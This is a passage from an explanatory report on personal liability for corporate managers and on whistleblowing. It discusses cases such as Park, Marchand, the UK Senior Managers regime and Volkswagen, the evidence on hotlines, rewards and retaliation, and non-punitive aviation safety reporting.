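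Even the best of these data record what a company did, but not who decided it or what they knew. When violations fell at the paper mills, head office may have bought new equipment, a plant manager may have slowed production, or an operator may have watched the gauges more closely. The data can't show which of them was responding to the fine, or whether managers had become more willing to listen to bad news. A violation is recorded the same way whether nobody noticed the problem or an operator warned that the mill was about to exceed its limit and her manager overruled her.

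## Laws that make directors and managers personally liable, and their measured effects

A regulator can fine a paper mill without finding out who let the discharge rise, but to punish a person, the state has to single someone out. Some laws punish people for what they knew about a hazard, some for holding a job with authority over it, and some for failing to find out about it. The basis for liability affects whether a manager is better off reading a warning or leaving it unread.

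### Whether the law makes ignorance pay

Suppose the heater manager loses a $50,000 bonus if he misses the launch date, and there is a 20% chance that the engineer's unread report describes a serious hazard. If he ships a dangerous heater and the law covers his conduct, he has a 25% chance of personally paying a $400,000 penalty.

If the law punishes only managers who knew about a hazard, the manager risks no penalty by leaving the report unread. If he reads it and finds a hazard, he faces an expected penalty of $100,000 for shipping, so he delays the launch and gives up his $50,000 bonus. Because he has a 20% chance of finding a hazard, reading the report costs him $10,000 on average.

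| What the law punishes | Expected cost of reading | Expected cost of not reading |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the hazard | $10,000 | $0 |
| Holding the responsible post | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Failing to find out | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The $20,000 is the chance of a hazard, times the chance of a penalty, times the size of the penalty. Doubling the penalty raises it to $40,000 but does not change the top row. A heavier penalty for knowing about a hazard makes a manager who has read the report more careful, but leaves strategic ignorance just as attractive.

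The other two rules give different results when an honest test misses the hazard. A manager who read a clean report can still be punished if the law holds him liable because of his post. If the law punishes failure to find out, he should avoid punishment, provided a court agrees that he looked hard enough. This second rule is fairer to careful people, but it also gives managers a reason to collect paperwork just to look careful.

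Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if he believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This partly closes the gap in laws that depend on what a person knew. The doctrine would cover a manager who told the engineer not to send her results, but probably not one who never asked for them, which is how most participants in the moral wiggle room experiment stayed ignorant.

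### Liability that comes with the post

The leading American case on holding managers liable because of their position is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971, and the FDA wrote again. Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found better conditions, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food.

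Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, and the jury convicted him on all five counts.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's post gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he had taken part in the violation or known he was doing wrong. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. A defendant who claims he was powerless to prevent the violation must produce some evidence of this, but prosecutors still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it.

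The doctrine makes ignorance a poor defence, but knowledge still mattered at Park's trial. Park argued that the president of a large company has to delegate, and that he had relied on dependable subordinates. Prosecutors used the 1970 letter to show he knew that his system of delegation had failed once before. The court allowed this evidence, accepting that jurors might want more than a company's bylaws before they blamed someone. A president who had never received the letter would have had a better chance with the jury, so the rule reduces but does not remove the motive to avoid learning about problems.

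Three justices dissented. They accepted that a responsible official could be guilty of a kind of negligence, but thought the trial judge's instruction was circular because it in effect told the jury to convict Park if they found him responsible. Their objection reflects the usual worry about liability based on a person's position, which is that a jury may punish someone for being in charge when something went wrong.

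The penalty was $50 on each count, or $250 in all, although the law allowed up to a year in prison. In an earlier case, the court had noted that Congress wanted to stop companies from treating penalties as a licence fee for illegitimate business. A $250 fine could easily look like such a fee without the criminal conviction.

The act at issue in *Park* covers food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, so it would not apply to the heater maker. A similar rule for heaters would not normally expose the engineer to liability, because she has no authority to stop the launch. It would expose the executives above her, which would give them a reason to ask what she had found.

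### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Civil courts enforce Delaware's duty of oversight, which is much harder to breach. It dates from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose employees had broken the law. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they ignore its warnings. Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the people its product hurt.

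The law firm Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags. Carelessness isn't enough, so directors are liable for failing to find out about a problem only when the failure is conscious or extreme.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, had contaminated its products and killed three people. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and the shareholder alleged that none of them reached the board. No rule required the managers to pass them on. JD Supra reports that managers gave the board general updates on operations and decided whether to mention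 food safety.

The directors pointed out that the company had followed food regulations. The court answered that this didn't show the board itself had a system for monitoring safety, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). For an ice cream maker, food safety was too important to leave to the managers' discretion.

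In Williamson's terms, *Marchand* addresses only one link in the chain, the one between senior management and the board. A board that must ask for safety reports can't rely as easily on managers' silence. But the ruling does much less for the links below. If Blue Bell's laboratory staff had kept the listeria results from their own managers, a board committee could have met every month without hearing of them.

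Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

Insurers paid that sum, as Delaware law allows, so the settlement did very little to penalize individual Boeing directors financially. The directors still went through a damaging lawsuit, and the settlement required changes to the company's safety governance.

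In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court reasoned that an officer must gather information about his own area and report serious warnings upward. The suit later ended without a finding that Fairhurst had breached the duty.

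This extension suits the problem of warnings better than the duty on directors does. A head of product safety may have no power to cancel a launch, but she can tell the chief executive or the board about a fault, as the extended duty requires. But it applies only to officers, and the heater engineer probably isn't one.

### Named responsibilities in British banks

A parliamentary commission said that senior bankers in Britain had avoided blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the rules Britain introduced in response. Since March 2016, every bank has had to assign its most important responsibilities, including responsibility for the effectiveness of its whistleblowing arrangements, to named senior managers. Each manager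 must have a written statement of what he or she answers for, and the bank must draw up a map showing how the responsibilities fit together.

Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control the part of the business they are responsible for, including when they delegate. The test covers failing to find out about problems as well as failing to act. Under this test, delegating also protects managers less than it protected people in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, where participants mostly blamed whoever made the final choice.

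The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB Bank, shows how this works. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which immediately failed. The problems affected all its branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and some lasted until December. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of British banks, found that Abarca had told the board that the main supplier was ready without making sure that TSB had obtained enough assurance from the supplier, or thinking hard enough about whether to investigate further.

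The regulator's case was that he had passed on reassurance without checking it, so it did not need to prove that he knew the platform would fail. Unchecked reassurance can do as much damage as a lost warning. A manager who could face such a case has good reason to question the technical staff before telling the board that everything is in order.

The Prudential Regulation Authority set his fine at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled (*Final Notice*, 2023). TSB had already paid £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much. The personal fine came five years after the failure, no sooner than many corporate penalties.

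British rules address some of the ways people avoid personal penalties. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, bars firms from paying an employee's FCA fine or insuring against one. Banks must hold back part of the bonuses of senior staff whose decisions could seriously affect the bank's risks, and can later cancel or reclaim those bonuses. A firm that hires such a person must ask for references covering the past six years, including any misconduct. In the heater example, these rules would still apply to the manager who took a better job before the fires became known.

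### Whether the British regime changed behaviour

In the PRA's 2020 survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had brought about positive and meaningful changes in the industry's behaviour. These figures are less impressive than they look because the respondents were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, and the PRA itself advised some caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions. Sample size is the smaller problem, since 120 well-chosen firms could represent the industry, but firms in a much larger survey would still be answering their regulator's questions.

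The evaluation's other evidence is more mixed:

- About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.
- In a separate survey of bank employees, the share who thought senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The group surveyed also widened over the period, so part of the rise may come from who answered.
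- Firms cut bonuses in response to nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the data didn't confirm that the regime had added to this.
- In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of 16 cases in which they had disciplined senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. There were about 7,850 senior management posts.

The last figure could mean that senior managers behaved well or that firms rarely disciplined them. The PRA thought the number looked modest. It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and most of the cases it had completed concerned the older rules. The journalist Huw Jones reported that lawyers were surprised by how few sanctions there were. In one of the rare cases, regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, in 2018 after he tried to identify a whistleblower. In April 2022, the FCA had 47 open investigations into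 senior managers, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

These rules can have an effect even when penalties are rare, because a person whom a bank has to name in writing as responsible for a risk may start asking about it. Banks told the PRA that board responsibilities had become clearer and handovers between senior staff had improved. Supervisors increasingly asked which manager was responsible for fixing a particular problem, which gave that manager a reason to look into it long before any penalty was likely.

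On the other hand, people can satisfy a "reasonable steps" test by keeping good records. UK Finance's *SMCR*, an account of an industry survey, reports complaints that the regime led people to focus on recording decisions rather than on a firm's culture as a whole. A record can protect an engineer if it preserves her objection and her manager's answer, but it is less useful if the manager writes it mainly to show that he held a meeting.

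The evaluation also considered whether the regime drives good people away. Some people consulted feared that firms would cautiously appoint people much like their existing executives, and some firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference. The PRA found that this initial nervousness had faded. It received 1,360 applications for approval in the year to September 2020 and had never formally rejected one, although firms withdrew 98 that year. This evidence can't settle the question, because the data don't include capable people who decide against a senior post.

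The government has decided to loosen the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets out a target, shared with the regulators, of halving the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. Under the reforms, firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, but these managers would still have to meet the same standards.

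The bigger change is to the Certification Regime, which requires firms to check each year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs, if their role could do significant harm. The Treasury plans to take this requirement out of statute and let regulators design something lighter, because many firms described the certificate as a formality. A minority said the requirement supports accountability below the senior managers, where many of the people who first see a problem work.

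The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) introduced a first set of smaller changes, most of which took effect on 24 April. The remaining changes need legislation, and the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government has since included the necessary provisions in a financial services bill.

### Bankers who had less to lose

Better evidence that personal liability changes decisions comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Under the traditional law, a husband controlled much of his wife's property, so his creditors could take it. New marital property laws protected the wife's assets, but only for couples who married after the law passed. Two bankers in the same town could therefore lose very different amounts if their banks failed, depending on when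 they had married.

Banks whose managers married after a law, and so had less personal liability, borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if liability was the cause. Wedding dates aren't random, and newly married bankers may differ from others in age or ambition, but this pattern makes it harder to attribute the results to such differences alone.

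The bankers with less at stake were slower to recognise losses, the opposite of what one would expect if personal liability always made people hide problems.

The likely reason is the kind of liability they faced. Under American law at the time, shareholders in a failed national bank could be required to pay an additional amount, up to the face value of their shares, whether or not they had known about the bank's problems. A banker who owned shares therefore gained no legal protection by ignoring a bad loan and had a strong interest in finding it early. The result supports liability that doesn't depend on knowledge, but it is weak evidence about laws that punish managers only for problems they knew about.

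The study also concerns financial losses, which fell on the bankers themselves when their banks failed. A dangerous heater mostly hurts other people, so its maker can stay in business for years while the harm goes on. Modern directors also have insurance that these bankers lacked, and Admati and colleagues' model predicts that fines on managers achieve little when someone else pays them.

### A chief executive who must sign

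The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook in a 2019 privacy settlement. The order also required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that the company was following its new privacy programme, and every year that it was complying with the whole order. A false certification could expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties.

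Because the chief executive has to sign, and nobody can personally check all of Facebook, he has to ask the staff in charge of each part to confirm their part to him, ideally in writing. If a privacy engineer has recorded an unsolved problem, her manager must then either report it or sign a statement he knows is untrue. At the heater maker, a quarterly certificate that every failed safety test had been reported to the board would have a similar effect.

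Prosecutors would normally have to prove that the person who signed knew the statement was false. This is a weakness because it restores part of the reward for ignorance. A chief executive may prefer to receive a clean certificate from subordinates without hearing their doubts. Much depends on whether he may rely on what they tell him and how much he must do to check it.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it released Facebook's executives, including Zuckerberg, from liability for earlier conduct. In 2023, the FTC accused the company, but not Zuckerberg, of breaching the order. The certifications led to no visible personal penalty in that dispute, and without a comparable company that had no certification requirement, it's hard to tell whether they improved anything inside Facebook.

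### Who was convicted at Volkswagen

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. US and German prosecutors also charged individuals.

| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | 40 months in prison (United States, 2017) |
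| Oliver Schmidt | Manager of an environmental and engineering office in Michigan | Seven years in prison (United States, 2017) |
| Jens Hadler | Former head of diesel engine development | Four and a half years in prison (Germany, 2025) |
| Rupert Stadler | Former chief executive of Audi, part of the Volkswagen group | Suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million (Germany, 2023) |
| Martin Winterkorn | Former chief executive of Volkswagen | Charged in both countries; a German court opened his trial in 2024, then suspended it because of his health |

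The people sent to prison had worked close to the engineering, while the most senior person convicted avoided prison. Liang had helped to develop the software and Schmidt had helped to deceive regulators, so neither was an innocent scapegoat. The better criticism is about who was not imprisoned.

Location partly explains who was convicted. Liang lived in California, and the FBI arrested Schmidt at a Florida airport, whereas Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. Differences in evidence explain more, because an engineer's part in a fraud shows up in code, test results and emails, while a chief executive may only have demanded a car that was both cheap and clean. Under a law that requires proof of knowledge, the people with the most technical knowledge are therefore more likely to be convicted, even if they had less power over the decision.

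Garrett found that most American settlements came without charges against individuals, and that those charged were mostly low-level employees, which suggests that this isn't peculiar to Volkswagen. His figures can't be used to count the guilty senior managers who escaped charges, since some frauds do begin at the middle levels of a company.

### American policy on individuals in 2026

The Justice Department now describes punishing individuals as its main goal. According to Holland & Knight's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach To Corporate Criminal Enforcement And Preview Policy* (2025), Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, said in December 2025 that punishing individuals deterred misconduct far better than a huge fine paid years after an investigation began. He also wanted prosecutors to pursue a company only when they could identify at least one guilty individual whose conduct could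 fairly be attributed to the company.

In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases. A company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problems can avoid prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances, but it must still give up what it gained from the misconduct and compensate victims. To get full credit, it must give prosecutors all the relevant facts about the individuals involved, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

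This gives prosecutors access to evidence they might never find on their own. But the company's lawyers usually run the internal investigation, and the company has an interest in tracing the problem to someone it can easily do without. At the heater maker, the lawyers would quickly find the project manager's email approving the launch, but they might find no written record of the executive telling him that missing the date would end his career.

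The newest step is a directive of 1 October 2026 to the department's fraud prosecutors. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* (2026) reports that they must give "great weight" to several factors when deciding whether to charge a company, including management's knowledge or involvement, concealment and threats to safety. The knowledge factor could encourage companies to keep warnings away from managers, although the concealment factor discourages this. The directive also tells the department to design incentives for whistleblowers, including those who took part in the crime. Such incentives could matter for someone in Liang's position, who can describe what his superiors asked for but has reason to fear that he would be the first convicted if he spoke up.

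### The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

Chief security officers often know more about a company's weaknesses than anyone else on its senior staff, but they usually can't set their own budget or delay a product. People in the profession took two American cases as a warning.

Joe Sullivan was chief security officer at Uber when hackers stole data on about 57 million drivers and passengers in 2016. The FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach, but Sullivan did not tell it about the theft. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

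Sullivan had real authority over how Uber responded to the breach, and the jury convicted him for hiding it, not for failing to prevent it. His case is therefore poor evidence that the law punishes people just for knowing about a problem. Evidence at the trial showed that he had told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the breach, but prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. This is fair evidence that the person who handles a problem is more exposed to prosecution than the boss who hears about it.

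In 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and Tim Brown, its head of information security, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's cyber defences. Hackers, whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence, had used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' systems. To show what Brown knew, the SEC relied partly on internal presentations and messages in which he and his colleagues had described the company's security weaknesses.

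Using candid internal warnings as evidence is uncomfortable, because companies need those warnings. A security chief who reads the complaint might decide to discuss the next weakness by telephone instead of in writing. In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website, which allegedly described much better protections than SolarWinds had. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court found that Brown had done anything wrong.

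The surviving claim concerned public statements Brown had helped to make, not his knowledge of weaknesses he couldn't fix. So neither case created a rule that would punish the heater engineer for reporting a fault and then being overruled. She would risk liability if she signed a false safety certificate or helped to hide the test from a regulator. But Brown spent two years as a defendant before the case ended, and people considering a job like his will notice that more than the legal distinction.

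Companies can make such jobs less risky by paying for legal defence and insurance. This is reasonable protection for someone with little power to decide, but it weakens the deterrent for a chief executive who ignored a warning. Delaware's rules don't distinguish between the two by how much power each had. A company could also give its head of safety the authority to stop a launch. That would make her easier to hold liable under a rule like the one in *Park*, but it would also let her prevent the harm she could be liable for.

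## What the data show about hotlines, whistleblower protection and rewards

An engineer who can't stop a launch may still be able to report the hazard through a company hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through internal channels at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from a company that runs hotlines.

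### What hotline records show

Stubben and Welch measured a company's hotline use by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in total. Their article *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives lawsuit figures from an earlier version of the study. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use.

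| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

A high number of hotline reports can be a good sign, because every company has problems and staff are more likely to report them if they trust the hotline. Suppose the heater maker has 100 problems and its staff report half of them, while a rival has 200 and its staff report a tenth. The heater maker receives 50 reports and the rival 20. Rewarding managers for a low count would favour the rival's managers, even though their company has twice as many problems. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) reports that some managers have tried to lower the count by changing the hotline's phone number or ignoring reports.

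They also found that secondhand reports and those with few details were especially useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. People tend to report minor problems, such as a broken thermostat, firsthand, but often know only indirectly that a colleague may be stealing. Others give few details at first because they want to find out whether they can trust the person who answers. This casts some doubt on the common belief that employees need solid data before speaking up.

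The link between busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits is still only a correlation. Companies with busier hotlines were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used their hotlines less. A well-run company might both advertise its hotline and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch reply that serious problems should produce more reports and more lawsuits, the opposite of what they found. That's a fair argument against one kind of error, but it doesn't rule out good management as a common cause.

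Fewer lawsuits may not mean fewer hazards, because a company that hears of a complaint early can settle quietly with the person who complained instead of repairing the fault. The study is good evidence that directors shouldn't panic when reports increase, but much weaker evidence that installing a hotline makes products safer.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles about each case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

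These figures attribute each exposure to whoever started it. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, that was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the journalist may have got the credit, so the 17% attributed to employees could be too low. The figures also leave out frauds that nobody exposed.

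In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. A likely reason is the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American health care, so more employees there can claim a reward. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other industry characteristics, although health care employees may still differ from other employees in ways that are hard to measure.

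### Whether rewards bring better information

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a better test of rewards, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions made suing more rewarding for whistleblowers. Each decision applied only in the courts below the appeals court that made it, so the researchers could compare those courts with others over the same period.

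Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits in the affected courts. The Justice Department investigated the average case there 36.5% longer, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, these shares should have fallen. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally didn't fall, although critics also fear that rewards lead people to bypass their employer. In a 2019 version of the paper, Dey and colleagues put that share at about half.

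The possibility of a reward may also deter misconduct. Research by Lee, as described by the business school Chicago Booth, found that companies exposed to state versions of the False Claims Act were 7% less likely to commit accounting fraud. Whistleblowers can make penalties heavier too. Compliance Week's *Study* reports research by Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde that found penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences almost twice as long when a whistleblower helped. Worse frauds may attract more whistleblowers, which could explain part of the difference, but an insider can also tell prosecutors who knew what.

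All of this research concerns fraud, and these rewards fit product hazards less well. The False Claims Act wouldn't normally help the heater engineer unless the government had bought the heaters. Paying her a share of the money recovered could also encourage her to wait. If she reports the fault before the launch and the company fixes it, there may be no fine to share, but if she reports it after 400 fires, her share could be large. A fixed payment for each confirmed hazard would remove that incentive, though someone would have to decide which hazards were real.

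### What speaking up costs

The employees in Dey and colleagues' sample usually said in their lawsuits that the company had ignored their concern. Only 6% said it had opened an internal investigation, and 10% described an attempted cover-up. More than a third said they had lost their jobs, about 16% reported harassment, and only 21% reported no retaliation. These claims come from people suing the company, so they may be one-sided.

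The researchers also used public records to compare whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age and position. The whistleblowers' estimated annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower one, five and ten years later, and the loss fell mainly on ordinary employees rather than managers. The estimates were based on the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, not individual pay, so they would miss a pay cut taken by someone who didn't move house.

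Dey and colleagues estimate the average expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. Whistleblowing is still a large gamble, because only 30% of the cases in the 2019 version of the paper ended in a settlement. An engineer with a mortgage has to consider that she could both lose her job and see the case fail.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when states substantially raised unemployment benefits, making job loss less costly, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also recorded more violations and penalties. This happened without paying employees to report or raising the fines for hazards. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, for example because relations with employees were poor. This suggests that fear of dismissal had kept people quiet, since a general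 change in the state's economy should have affected other companies too.

Laws against retaliation can also prevent injuries if breaking them is expensive. American employers could traditionally dismiss workers for almost any reason, including a safety complaint. State courts made an exception for workers who had reported wrongdoing or claimed compensation for an injury. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980, and 42 had by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that the exception reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11% to 13%.

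This exception allowed dismissed workers to seek punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish the employer. Protections passed by state legislatures had less consistent effects, and worked better where employers faced larger penalties for breaking them. The federal ban on retaliating against workers who complain to OSHA carries no fine.

This is some of the best evidence that a penalty on the company can protect people who know about safety risks, provided it punishes retaliation as well as the accident. Some of the improvement may not have come from workers' warnings, because the exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation, and more claims would raise the employer's insurance costs. As with OSHA's press releases, the effect was larger where workers had a union.

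Complaints to the government may be rare. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed American workers in shops and food service and found that only 26.5% of those who had experienced a violation, such as unpaid overtime, had complained. Most had gone to managers, and just 1.4% had reported to a state or federal agency. These workers had lost money themselves, so an engineer worried about the safety of strangers' houses may have even less reason to call a regulator.

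A penalty on one company can also encourage employees elsewhere to report. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025, preliminary draft) uses the same penalty cutoff for OSHA's press releases that Johnson used to study violations. A release led to about 15% more tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry. The effect was modest, with 554 releases producing roughly 460 extra tips, and it faded after about six months. It came mainly from releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and appeared only when the news covered them. Part of the improvement near a fined factory may therefore have come from workers who learned that someone would act on a complaint.

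### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) studied individual whistleblowers in more detail in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, to help governments design a reporting office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, and one in five concerned safety violations. Some of the figures below are ranges because the sources weren't always conclusive.

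| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge as a motive | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| First report made inside the organisation | 50% |
| Final report made outside it | At least 83% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The shift from internal to external reporting is probably the most useful finding for companies. Half of these people first raised the problem inside their organisation, and most of that half must have gone outside it afterwards. Doubt that anyone would act had discouraged at least 40% from reporting, about as many as fear of retaliation had.

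Only four of the 30 people in the table used a legal process that could have paid them, so the table is weak evidence about whether money matters. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, possibly more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays, because they may be giving up very well-paid careers. Beri and Baker also want penalties to exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. They recommend a ban on retaliation, witness protection against threats of violence, secure anonymous reporting, and an advice service for people unsure whether they have seen a violation.

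The office would also need publicity and enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics cited by Beri and Baker say only 30 to 50 people sort them. With 40 people, each would sort more than 600 tips that year.

A list of famous whistleblowers can't show what makes someone speak up. Even if 87% had a moral motive, the same share of the colleagues who stayed silent may have felt just as strongly. The researchers noted what they could find about such colleagues, but the sample has no cases in which everyone stayed silent or the company fixed the problem after the first report. Internal channels may therefore look worse in these cases than they are in general. Beri and Baker suspect that the figure for anonymity is too low, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. The sample is also small. Even if 30 cases were chosen at random from all whistleblowers,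 a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

### Reporting without punishment in aviation

Most of these whistleblowers reported what other people had done. A pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude has to report her own mistake, and she may be the only person who noticed it. Other pilots could learn from her account, but she has little reason to give it if the regulator will use it to suspend her licence.

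The United States began its Aviation Safety Reporting System after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation weren't sharing information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, collected the reports itself at first and achieved little. NASA took over in 1976 so that pilots could report to an organisation with no power over their licences.

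The system protects pilots in two ways. First, the FAA promises not to use the report, or anything learned from it, to take action against them. Second, if the FAA discovers the violation some other way, it waives the penalty as long as the pilot filed a report within ten days. To see why the second protection matters, suppose the FAA has a 10% chance of discovering the violation without the report, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000.

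| Protection | Expected cost if she reports | Expected cost if she stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| FAA can't use the report | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| FAA also waives the penalty | $0 | $2,000 |

With only the first protection, she gains nothing by reporting, but the waiver makes a report a kind of insurance. Pilots often file for this reason, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. The regulator learns what happened even if their motive is selfish.

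The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of these to the authorities with the person's name on them. The violation must be inadvertent, and the pilot must not have been found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. The waiver removes the penalty but not the official finding of a violation, according to the law firm Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. A second violation within five years should therefore bring the usual punishment. FAA (2021) guidance records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management, so that promise seems to have been kept.

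People may report less when their reports are no longer confidential. According to slides by the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007), a freedom of information law forced it to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997, and in 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996. This is one small country's own account, but the drop came soon after the disclosure, and the change concerned publicity rather than punishment.

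Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. Pilots and air traffic controllers must now report incidents, and in return the law shields them from penalties and disclosure. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, anyone who breaks the confidentiality commits an offence. In a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, Denmark said the reports had revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have ended up on a runway at the wrong time, and that the aviation authority and service providers had acted on them. It is much harder to say how many crashes this prevented, because crashes are so rare.

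### Punishing people for errors and learning about them

The European air traffic agency Eurocontrol argued that unwarranted prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture in which people report little, according to the journalist Julian Moxon. But protecting everyone who reports would also protect people who deserve punishment. FlightGlobal describes another objection, that other professions would demand the same treatment, and proposes limiting the protection to work in which managing safety is paramount.

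The aviation rules manage the conflict by treating honest mistakes differently from deliberate wrongdoing. If the heater engineer chose the wrong connector and reports it after a test, her position is much like the pilot's, and punishing her would mostly teach her colleagues to hide their mistakes. The Gree executives, who knowingly kept selling, would not qualify for a waiver under rules like these.

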